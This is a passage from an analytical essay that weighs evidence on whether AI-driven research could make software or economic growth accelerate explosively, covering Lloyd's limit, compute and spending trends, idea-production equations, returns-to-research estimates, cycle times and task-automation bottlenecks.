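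### Reversible computing and Lloyd's limit

Landauer's minimum heat applies only when a computer erases information. An ordinary AND gate does this because it outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough of the input to run the step backwards, so in principle it need not produce this heat. Reversible circuits would return most of their electrical energy to the power supply, whereas an ordinary chip turns nearly all of it into heat.

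A reversible circuit has to charge and discharge slowly to save energy. At a tenth of the speed, it loses about a tenth as much energy per operation, but doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many chips. While electricity makes up only a tenth of the cost, the energy saved is worth less than the extra chips. The trade would become more favorable if chips became very cheap. Ho and colleagues leave reversible computing, optical computing and chips that compute inside their memory out of their estimate, so their 207-fold limit applies only to present technology.

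The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated a limit on computation that applies to any technology. Quantum mechanics restricts how quickly a system with a given amount of energy can change from one distinct state to another. A kilogram of matter, converted entirely into energy, could perform at most about 10⁵¹ operations per second on 10³¹ bits. Vinding quotes Lloyd's comparison with computers of the time, which performed about 10¹⁰ operations per second on 10¹⁰ bits. If performance kept doubling every two years, computers would reach the limit in about 250 years.

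Nobody expects to build a computer that reaches Lloyd's limit, since it would have to control as much energy as a large nuclear explosion releases. The limit does mean that exponential progress in computing must end within a few centuries, but it is too far away to have caused the slowdown of 2005.

### Checking the forecasts of 2021 to 2023

Forecasts about AI provide a more direct test. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI found that the computing power used for the largest training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing more than elevenfold a year. Vinding acknowledged in 2021 that this counted against his view, but wrote that the growth did not appear to have continued after 2018. He also thought much of it had been unsustainable, and pointed out that DeepMind had lost more than a billion dollars from 2016 to 2018.

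The growth rate fell, but growth continued. Training compute for leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch's *Trends in AI*, for a total increase of around 10,000-fold. Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Grok 4's training run in 2025, the largest listed in an Epoch AI overview of its research, took about 5 × 10²⁶.

Lohn and Musser made a more precise forecast in January 2022. They thought the doubling every 3.4 months had lasted more or less until GPT-3, and calculated what would happen if it continued. A single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and more than the entire output of the United States by June 2026. Even if computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would move only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend had to break within two or three years.

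They were right that the old trend would break. If it had continued, the largest training run in mid-2025 would have used about 1,000 times as much computing power as Grok 4 did. But growth slowed only to fivefold, which is still extremely fast, and their conclusion that progress would have to rely more on algorithms and applications was only partly right.

In 2023 Vinding used their work in a broader forecast. He expected the growth of AI capabilities to slow within a few years because of the cost of computing power, the slow improvement of memory and a shortage of text to train on.

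He cited figures showing that memory capacity and bandwidth grew 1.4- to 2-fold every two years, and the bandwidth of NVIDIA's chips has indeed grown at about that rate. But engineers have found ways to use the chips more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If memory had become the main bottleneck, the capacity to run agents should have grown more slowly than computing capacity.

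The first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which Vinding quoted, forecast that AI companies would use up high-quality text "likely before 2026". The revised version estimates that training sets will match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if companies train models on more text than is most efficient. It also lists possible remedies, including text written by AI systems and methods that learn more from the same text. The shortage may still come, but it did not slow AI by the date Vinding gave.

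Growth in AI capabilities has not slowed so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. The index has no natural zero, so a percentage growth rate would be meaningless, but the steady rise in points is not the slowdown that Vinding expected.

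### More spending or more progress per dollar

Computing power can grow rapidly despite diminishing returns if companies spend more each year. Epoch estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the fivefold annual growth in computing power by this figure leaves a gain of about 43 percent a year in computing power per dollar, close to what Epoch found for chip prices. In logarithmic terms, nearly four fifths of the growth came from spending.

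Chip sales show a similar pattern. In Epoch's data, buyers spent $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Spending grew 16-fold and performance per dollar about 2.5-fold, so the computing power sold per quarter grew about 40-fold. Spending accounted for three quarters of that growth, again in logarithmic terms.

Spending on training runs can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long. If the largest run cost $1 billion today, at that rate the largest would cost over $500 billion in five years, and in just over eight years it would cost as much as the United States now produces in a year. Chip supply sets another limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as training compute. Unless training runs become longer, the largest one has to double its share of the new chips every year.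 If it used 1 percent today, it would need all of them in under seven years. Lohn and Musser's argument therefore still holds, but growth would hit these limits later than they projected.

Better software lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model with a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Better hardware accounts for about 1.5-fold of that, and the remaining 3- to 7-fold comes from better algorithms, more efficient ways of running models, and competition between sellers. The first two are software improvements, which counts against Vinding's view that software can improve only about as fast as hardware. However, researchers needed ever more computing power to find and test the new methods.

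New levels of performance can be hard to reach even when the price of an old level is falling. Gundlach and colleagues stress that much of the progress on difficult tests required more expensive models. Each further point on Epoch's index has come with about 12 percent more training compute and 9 percent more spending on the largest runs. If the index depended on training compute alone, holding spending constant would slow its rise from 14 points a year to about 3. Better algorithms would make the actual slowdown smaller.

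Performance per dollar also has a weakness as a measure of returns to research, because it reflects what buyers pay for chips and not the work of designing them. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell 18-fold while Moore's law held a constant pace. Chips could keep improving by 40 or 50 percent a year even as each improvement took more researchers than the last.

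## When a self-improving system speeds up and when it slows down

Economists use one equation to describe the balance between the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and rising research effort. With a small change, the same equation shows when a system that does its own research would speed up.

### Steady growth with harder ideas

The usual version goes back to a 1995 article by Charles Jones:

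growth rate of A = θ × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or an economy's TFP. S is research effort, measured in effective researchers, and θ is a constant that sets how productive research is to begin with. λ accounts for duplicated research. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and at λ = 0.5 twice as many researchers achieve only 1.4 times as much. β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth that a given research effort brings, while at β = 0.2 it lowers that growth by only 13 percent.

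Suppose research effort grows at a rate n. The growth rate of technology, g, stays constant only if S^λ rises exactly as fast as A^β, so that the two cancel. S^λ grows at the rate λn and A^β at the rate βg, which gives

g = λn ÷ β

Growth tends to return to this rate. If technology grows faster than this, ideas get harder to find more quickly than research effort rises, so growth slows down. If technology grows more slowly, research effort rises faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, so growth speeds up.

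Moore's law shows how ideas can get harder to find for four decades without growth slowing. In Bloom and colleagues' data, research effort on chips grew by about 6.7 percent a year from 1971 to 2014. With λ = 1 and their estimate of 0.2 for β, the formula gives growth of 34 percent a year, close to the 35 percent they observed. This isn't an independent test, because they calculated β from the same data. Sustaining that growth requires research effort to keep growing. If n fell to zero, growth would gradually fall towards zero too.

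### When technology supplies its own researchers

So far, people have done the research, and their number has not depended on A. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. S then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

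Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. Their ratio, r = λ ÷ β, is the returns to research, so the threshold is r = 1. Roughly, r is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

The table works through two cases with β = 1. In both, the first doubling takes a year.

| | λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) | λ = 1.4 (r = 1.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one doubling of A on useful research | × 1.62 | × 2.64 |
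| Effect on the difficulty of further progress | × 2 | × 2 |
| Effect on the growth rate | × 0.81 | × 1.32 |
| Length of the fifth doubling | 28 months | 4 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 30 years | just under 4 years |

Ideas get harder at the same rate in both cases. But in the second, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 50 months. No real system could double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop being accurate before the 50 months are up.

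A λ of 1.4 would be unusual, since it means twice as many researchers achieve more than twice as much. Human researchers get in each other's way, so economists normally assume a λ of at most 1. The same r of 1.4 could come from λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, and each doubling would raise the growth rate by only 15 percent. So r determines whether growth speeds up, but not how abruptly, which depends on the difference between λ and β.

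Automation would still matter if r were below 1. Suppose λ = 0.7, β = 1 and the stock of computers grows by 10 percent a year. The number of AI researchers then grows with both the hardware and the software, and software progress settles at λn ÷ (β − λ), or about 23 percent a year. If the researchers were human and their number grew by 10 percent a year, software progress would settle at 7 percent. Automation would therefore make software progress more than three times as fast, but progress would not keep accelerating.

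The equation also helps explain Naam's example of Intel. A β of 0.2 for chips implies an r of about 5, far above the threshold, yet Intel did not have runaway growth. Faster chips helped its engineers but could not replace them, and the number of engineers grew by only a few percent a year. So the steady pace of chip progress is compatible with very high returns to research, as long as people still do the work that limits that pace.

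### The demographic reply to Vinding

One reply to Vinding starts from this balance. People have always made the easiest discoveries first, so the easy gains have always seemed to be running out. Growth still rose over the centuries because more and more people were looking for new discoveries. Someone in the year 0 could have called farming, cities and trade one-time gains, but would have been wrong to expect no further acceleration. On this account, growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century because richer people began to have fewer children, so higher output no longer produced more inventors.

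The economist Michael Kremer set out the theory behind this reply in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that each person has some chance of inventing something and that, for most of history, better technology led to more people rather than higher incomes. More people then meant more inventions, which allowed still more people. Kremer found that for most of the past million years, the growth rate of the world's population had been roughly proportional to the size of that population.

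This loop was more powerful than the software loop above. Suppose that land contributes a third of output and that people have just enough to live on. If technology doubles, the population can grow eightfold before income per person falls back to its old level. S then rises with the cube of A, and growth speeds up if r is above one third. Bloom and colleagues estimate a β of 3.1 for the whole American economy, which implies an r of 0.32, almost exactly at that threshold. Growth could therefore have accelerated in the past even if ideas were hard to find.

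Kremer also compared regions that lost contact when the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which together formed the most populous region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, followed by Australia and then Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. His theory predicts this order, but there are only five cases, and the regions also differed in their climates and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

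His theory allowed for birth rates to fall once people became rich, which simpler extrapolations did not. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) recalls a 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026, but population growth began to slow within a decade.

Vinding does not think the year 0 is a fair comparison. He argues that no earlier gain was as final as sending messages at the speed of light, and that no earlier fall in growth lasted for three doublings of the economy. He also points out that American total factor productivity (TFP) growth has fallen even though the number of researchers has grown rapidly, so adding researchers no longer seems to make up for advances becoming harder to find.

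His last point is a good objection to the simplest version of the reply. American research effort rose 23-fold, or about 4.5 percent a year, which is several times as fast as the population grew. Lower birth rates can explain why research effort stopped accelerating, but there was no shortage of researchers.

But rising effort and falling growth can also occur together without any change in how research works. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, research effort that grows by 4.5 percent a year can sustain TFP growth of about 1.4 percent. Growth of 1.9 percent, Gordon's figure for 1920 to 1970, was too fast to last. The equation therefore accounts for about half a point of the 1.5-point fall in growth. Even that may be an overestimate, because Bloom and colleagues estimated β from data that include the slowdown. If the slowdown had other causes, the true β is lower and growth could have stayed higher.

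The reply is right that falling research productivity does not rule out acceleration, and that the old loop between output and population has broken. But AI would restore that loop only if it supplied research effort as readily as farming once supplied people, and if the returns were high enough.

### Growth modes and fitted curves

Growth accelerates smoothly in Kremer's theory, but Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history as a series of jumps. Hanson fitted three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) to estimates of world output. The economy grew at a steady rate within each mode, about a hundred times as fast as in the one before.

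If Hanson is right, the slowdown since the 1960s matters less, because growth within one mode is a poor guide to when the next will begin. Vinding's comparison of growth rates three doublings apart is better evidence against smooth acceleration than against another jump. But there have been only two jumps, and Hanson himself wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a third. His curves also don't explain the jumps. One possible cause is a change in how research effort depends on technology, which would change growth abruptly in the idea equation.

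In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a smoothly accelerating curve to world output since 10,000 BC. He added random shocks, so that one period of unusually fast or slow growth tends to affect the next. In his central projection, output becomes infinite in 2047. He did not believe this would happen, but took the projection as a sign that long-run growth has been unstable.

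The curve has fit the data poorly since about 1980. Roodman acknowledged that recent growth had been slower and steadier than one would expect from the earlier data. Vinding adds that the error looks small on a chart covering thousands of years but spans two to three doublings of the economy. He thinks a curve that rises to a peak around 1960 and then falls symmetrically would fit better.

It probably would, but he chose the peak after seeing the data, and a curve for output alone can't show why growth peaked. World population growth peaked in the late 1960s, so if the link between output and population drove the acceleration, Roodman's curve should have started to fail at about the time it did. His projection of 2047 is therefore weak evidence for an explosion, because it assumes that the feedback loop between output and population still works, when it has visibly stopped.

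### Davidson's two probabilities

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), also written for Open Philanthropy, takes the broken loop into account. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth before 2100, by the 30 percent threshold, at more than 10 percent. He gave at least a 25 percent chance that by 2100 the world economy will be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing 1.4 percent a year. His central estimate of the chance of this slowdown was around 40 percent, though he said the estimate was not stable.

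These numbers differ depending on whether AI can replace human workers. If it can't, population growth and schooling will contribute less and less, as in Jones's account, and growth should fall. If it can, people could invest output in more AI workers, as they once in effect invested it in more children.

In that case the whole economy could accelerate even with an r far below 1. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked out the condition in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). Suppose people double every input they can make more of, including machines, AI workers and AI researchers. If these inputs account for 68 percent of output, doubling them directly raises output by 0.68 doublings. Doubling research effort eventually adds another r doublings through better technology. With r = 0.32 the two add up to one, so output doubles as well and can pay for the next doubling at the same pace.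 Growth speeds up if the sum is above one:

share of inputs that people can multiply + r > 1

Labour receives more than half of income today, and nobody can increase the number of workers at will, so the sum is well below 1. If AI and robots could do all work and only land and natural resources stayed fixed, with perhaps 10 percent of income, the sum would be about 1.2. An r above 1 is therefore necessary only for an explosion in software on fixed hardware. A growth explosion in the whole economy could happen with lower returns, but it would need far more physical construction and would start more slowly. It would also require machines that can replace people in nearly all tasks, and inputs without substitutes could prevent that.

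The slowdown in Vinding's argument is therefore evidence about an economy in which the sum is below one. It supports Davidson's second probability more than it counts against his first.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Under steady growth, g = rn, so dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it gives a simple estimate of r. These estimates vary widely.

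| Technology | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | about 5 |
| Software for computer vision | about 1.4 |
| AI software in general | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Software for chess | about 0.8 |
| TFP, whole US economy | about 0.3 |

The first and last figures follow from Bloom and colleagues' data. The estimates for vision and chess come from *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024), by Besiroglu, Erdil and Anson Ho. Stockfish, the chess program, has unusually good records because volunteers test each proposed change in thousands of games. Some estimates are above the threshold and others below, but each is uncertain enough that the true value could be on the other side.

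The range for AI software comes from *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden. Their median estimate of r was 1.2 when AI systems take over AI research, and they assumed it would fall as software approached its limits. From this, they estimated a chance of about 60 percent that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about 20 percent that more than ten years would. These probabilities depend on ranges they chose by judgement.

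Much of the uncertainty is about what counts as research effort. Suppose AI algorithms become three times as efficient every year, while the number of researchers grows by 50 percent and the computing power for their experiments grows fivefold. Then r is 2.7 (log 3 ÷ log 1.5) if only researchers count, 0.7 if only computing power counts, and 1.1 if the two matter equally. The same progress can therefore imply an explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much of it the experiments made possible. When the hardware is fixed, the number of AI researchers can still grow even though the computing power for experiments can't.

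Newer work has also cast doubt on the measure of progress. A common estimate is that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the innovations behind this figure in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In small models, these innovations accounted for a gain of less than 100-fold. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, a design whose advantage grows with computing power. If so, part of what looked like returns to research was a return to larger computers. That would lower r for researchers with a fixed stock of hardware, but the paper does not estimate r, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

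The estimates therefore don't show whether software progress alone could accelerate explosively. But they are evidence against assuming a slowdown by default, because several are near or above the threshold for acceleration even after accounting for ideas getting harder to find.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Thorstad thinks the evidence is much too weak to support the hypothesis that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to human intelligence. He sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention, so his argument is not aimed mainly at predictions of 30 percent growth a year.

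The hypothesis requires intelligence to grow very fast. At 2 percent a year, a thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years, and even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most advocates therefore assume that growth accelerates towards infinity. In one of Nick Bostrom's examples, intelligence reaches infinity in 18 months. Thorstad argues that such a claim is initially very improbable and needs correspondingly strong evidence.

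How improbable a sharp acceleration of growth seems depends on what one compares it with. Industrial growth would have seemed just as extraordinary to someone who knew only farming societies. This is a reason not to dismiss growth of 30 percent a year, about ten times the present rate, but it gives much less support to a thousandfold increase in intelligence within months.

He also argues that new ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the remaining fish are the hardest to catch. AI researchers might cope better with large amounts of existing knowledge, but he argues that they would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems themselves. Even a small decline in research productivity would compound into a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

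That is true, but research effort would compound too. In the case above with r = 1.4, ten doublings make ideas 1,024 times as hard to find, while useful research rises about 16,000-fold, so growth becomes 16 times as fast. With r = 0.7, useful research rises only 128-fold and growth falls to an eighth. Ideas become harder to find by the same factor in both cases, so that factor alone doesn't determine whether growth speeds up or slows down. Thorstad himself notes that Davidson's and Roodman's models already include diminishing research productivity, so the disagreement is over the size of r.

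His evidence on intelligence itself is a bigger problem for advocates. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. He also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, which found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence grows this slowly relative to its inputs, an intelligence explosion would require those inputs to grow implausibly fast.

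A partial answer is that whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against a fixed opponent improve tenfold each decade, which is exponential growth. Neither description is more correct. The models in this section avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently software uses computers. But they predict an explosion in the amount of AI labour, which is not the same as an explosion in intelligence, because a million copies of a mediocre researcher might still miss what one excellent researcher would see.

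### The defences by Chalmers, Bostrom and Yudkowsky

The philosopher David Chalmers defended the hypothesis in 2010 with the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He argued, as an example, that the difference between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer while an average person designs nothing important.

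Thorstad answers that one moment in the early history of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, can't show what would happen over a long series of improvements. Thorstad also argues that many people may have been as intelligent as Turing without being able to design a computer, so the example is about design ability, which Turing's machines had little or none of. Both criticisms are convincing. The thesis amounts to a claim that returns stay high at every level, and one example can't establish that.

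Bostrom's argument, in *Superintelligence* (2014), is closer to the idea equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance might be low, such as better hardware, more data to learn from, or a single clever programming insight. Thorstad thinks some of these could plausibly improve the system but sees no reason why any of them should sustain an explosion. He regards the appeal to a single insight as little more than a restatement of the hypothesis.

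To get a curve that rises towards infinity, Bostrom also assumed that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls in inverse proportion to the system's intelligence. He cited Moore's law as support. Thorstad objects that the law held only because research effort rose 18-fold, so hardware must have become harder to improve.

But this argument confuses percentage gains with absolute gains. The effort per added transistor fell more than 100,000-fold, so in Bostrom's units recalcitrance fell almost as fast as he assumed. With β = 0.2, progress would have accelerated sharply if research effort had risen in proportion to the number of transistors. Thorstad's other objection remains, because transistors are not intelligence. Moore's law is evidence of high returns in chip design, but it doesn't show how much intelligence the chips would bring.

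In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for broader evidence on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind can improve by using each gain in ability to look for the next one. One of his main examples is human evolution, in which brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years, with no sign that each further gain in intelligence took natural selection much longer than the last. He also noted that chips kept doubling in power while their designers' brains ran at the same speed, and argued that progress would have accelerated if the designers' minds had run on those chips.

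The chip example supports the same conclusion as an r above 1 and has the same weakness, because the designers would also have needed factories and experiments. Evolution is more independent evidence, but it covers only the range up to human intelligence, and natural selection did not use the larger brains to design the next ones. If Vinding is right that culture explains most of what humans can do, brain size may also be a poor measure of the gains. The evidence makes steep diminishing returns just above the human level somewhat less likely, but it does not show how far the gains would continue.

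### How long each cycle takes

The idea equation assumes that each tiny improvement in AI immediately helps to produce the next, which is why the curve can reach infinity in a finite time. In reality, AI researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can contribute. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity in a finite time.

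If every cycle takes at least some fixed time, such as a month, only finitely many cycles can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite, however large the gains per cycle. Suppose each system builds a successor whose capability exceeds its own by the square of its own capability. Growth would then be extremely fast and its rate would keep rising, but it would reach a vertical asymptote only if feedback were instantaneous.

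Ord shows that growth reaches infinity in finite time exactly when the sum of the cycle times is finite and the sum of the gains is infinite. The cycles therefore have to shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total to be finite. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, they add up to two years. If they last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total has no limit, and growth does not reach infinity at any finite date. When the cycles do shrink fast enough, adding the same amount in each one is enough for growth to reach infinity.

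In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which computers do all the work of making faster computers. If the first doubling of speed took two years, the next would take one year, then half a year, and speed would be infinite after four years. Real improvement cycles are unlikely to shrink like this. Ord's examples range from seconds for changing the software around a model to months for training a new one and decades for replacing the machines that print chips. The fastest cycles improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains soon if the slower cycles don't keep up.

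A minimum cycle time would change the case with r = 1.4, in which the first doubling took 12 months and the sixth would take only three. If each new system brought one doubling and took at least three months to develop, growth would stop accelerating once doublings took three months. Software would then improve 16-fold a year until it came near its limits. Ord considers a path like this plausible: growth at a human pace, then acceleration as machines shorten the cycles, then steady growth at a much higher rate, and finally a plateau.

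This removes the most extreme version of the explosion but not the version that matters most for Vinding's argument, because growth of 30 percent a year can happen without an asymptote. Even if automation only made AI research ten times as fast and left the shape of the curve unchanged, each year would bring as much progress as a decade would have without automation.

Ord also shows that returns measured over a limited range can't settle whether growth will eventually reach infinity, because that depends on what happens at every higher level. Low returns at one stage can give way to higher ones, and the reverse. Measurements of r above 1 are evidence for acceleration over the range measured, just as slower growth since the 1960s is evidence about the economy of those decades. Ord suggests that AI companies report their generation times, which are easier to measure than intelligence and would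 show whether the self-improvement loop is getting shorter.

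## Bottlenecks, and what AI-assisted research has shown so far

The idea equation is simplest when AI systems do all the research, but at present they do some of it and people do the rest. Most parts of research can then become far faster while research as a whole speeds up only a little, because the other parts still take as long as before.

### Why a fast part can leave the whole slow

Suppose a programmer needs 20 hours to add a feature to an app, 10 to write the code and 10 to test it and find out what users want. If an AI system writes the code instantly, she still needs 10 hours, so she is only twice as fast. A tool that wrote the code ten times as fast would already have cut the total to 11 hours. Engineers know the rule behind this as Amdahl's law:

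overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (unchanged share of the work + faster share ÷ its speed-up)

To become ten times as fast, she would need a tool that did 90 percent of her work instantly.

In this example, no amount of code can make up for missing tests. Other inputs can replace each other more easily, and economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of machines and firms respond by using 2 percent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2. Inputs are substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and when they are complements, the scarcer one limits output. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when one of two equally important inputs increases and the other stays the same.

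| Increase in one input | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5 the gains match the programmer's, and even an unlimited supply of one input only doubles output.

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a similar effect in whole economies. Playing a string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes today as it did in 1800, while a factory worker produces many times more. Concert halls have to raise musicians' pay roughly in line with factory pay, or the musicians would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. It contributes to the shift of spending to services, which gives the parts of the economy where productivity grows slowest more weight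 in overall growth.

The same can happen within research. With the tenfold faster coding tool, testing takes 10 of the programmer's 11 hours, so even a perfect coding tool would save her only one more hour. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) made this problem central to the economics of AI, and *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) lists several later studies that apply it to the production of ideas.

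### Automation with and without an explosion

In a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, production requires many tasks that substitute poorly for one another (an elasticity of substitution below 1). Machines do the automated tasks, people do the rest, and the automated share rises over time. Automating more tasks raises machines' share of income, but their work also becomes cheaper as it becomes more plentiful, which lowers that share. These two effects can balance, so that the economy grows at a steady rate while automation continues. The model can therefore explain why a long history of automation has not caused explosive growth, without assuming that ideas are running out.

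A simple example shows how much depends on the last tasks. Suppose making a product requires 100 equally long tasks, an automated task takes no time, and people automate one task every year.

| Task automated that year | Growth in output per worker |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1% |
| 51st | 2% |
| 91st | 11% |
| 97th | 33% |
| 99th | 100% |

In this example, growth takes 50 years to rise from 1 to 2 percent, a change that other influences could easily hide, and passes 30 percent only with the 97th task. Vinding argues that growth should have risen as machines took over one cognitive domain after another, but here the rise is too small for decades to be a good test of what will happen at the end.

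If people automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, growth stays at 1 percent forever. Aghion and colleagues get steady growth from an assumption of this kind, so their result depends on automation slowing down as fewer tasks remain.

Growth can still explode in their model. If machines do every task in production, output no longer depends on the number of workers, and growth speeds up for as long as technology improves. If machines also do every research task, output can in theory become infinite in a finite time. Partial automation can be enough if the elasticity is 1 and the returns to research and investment are high. With an elasticity below 1, machines must do all the essential tasks.

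### Weak links in American growth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back production "weak links". Their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimates how much automation has contributed to American growth. No official statistics record which tasks firms automated in which year, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

They found that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. They also calculated that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in private business TFP up to 2023 would not have happened, even if machines had kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Most of the gain came from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

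This supports Vinding's view that better tools have driven growth and that many bottlenecks limit it, but not his forecast of a continued gradual decline. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, and growth speeds up for at least the next 50 years. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of private business as a whole, but incomes become infinite around 2060 if AI makes the whole economy grow like the computer industry.

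Jones and Tonetti consider even the second outcome notably slow. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog that criticises their work, gives growth of 13 percent in 2040 for this simulation. If growth then rose in inverse proportion to the time left until 2060, it would pass 30 percent, the usual threshold for explosive growth, in about 2051. Some AI researchers forecast a faster explosion.

The simulations depend heavily on how fast automation spreads, and past industries may be a poor guide to that. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and therefore expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example that computers can invert matrices very fast,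 but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He thinks machines must take over the vast majority of such links before growth accelerates.

### Whether research labour can replace computing power

Computing power may also be a bottleneck in AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. More AI researchers would be of limited use if they all had to wait for the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out how much this matters when the stock of chips is fixed.

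If labour and computing power are substitutes, additional AI researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, for instance by designing each one more carefully. Software progress then explodes if r is above 1. If the two are complements, the fixed number of experiments caps research effort, and progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

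They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, so they looked at how much more of it the companies used per employee. They found an elasticity of 2.6, which means that when wages double relative to the price of computing power, a company uses about six times as much computing power per employee.

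This calculation treats all computing power alike, although experiments on larger models need more of it. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated it, replacing total computing power with the number of experiments a company could run on models close in size to its largest. Such experiments have become more expensive even though chips have become cheaper. The estimated elasticity was then −0.1, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make labour and experiments almost perfect complements.

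One result favours the second version. Accounting for the size of the largest models completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first version had described research correctly. But the data are weak. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 puts experiments at nine times the final training runs. Getting the ratio wrong would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

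Even if experiments are essential, better researchers might learn more from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand times as many tests. An AI system that kept improving at such predictions would ease the limit on experiments without any new chips.

### Faster coding and slower results

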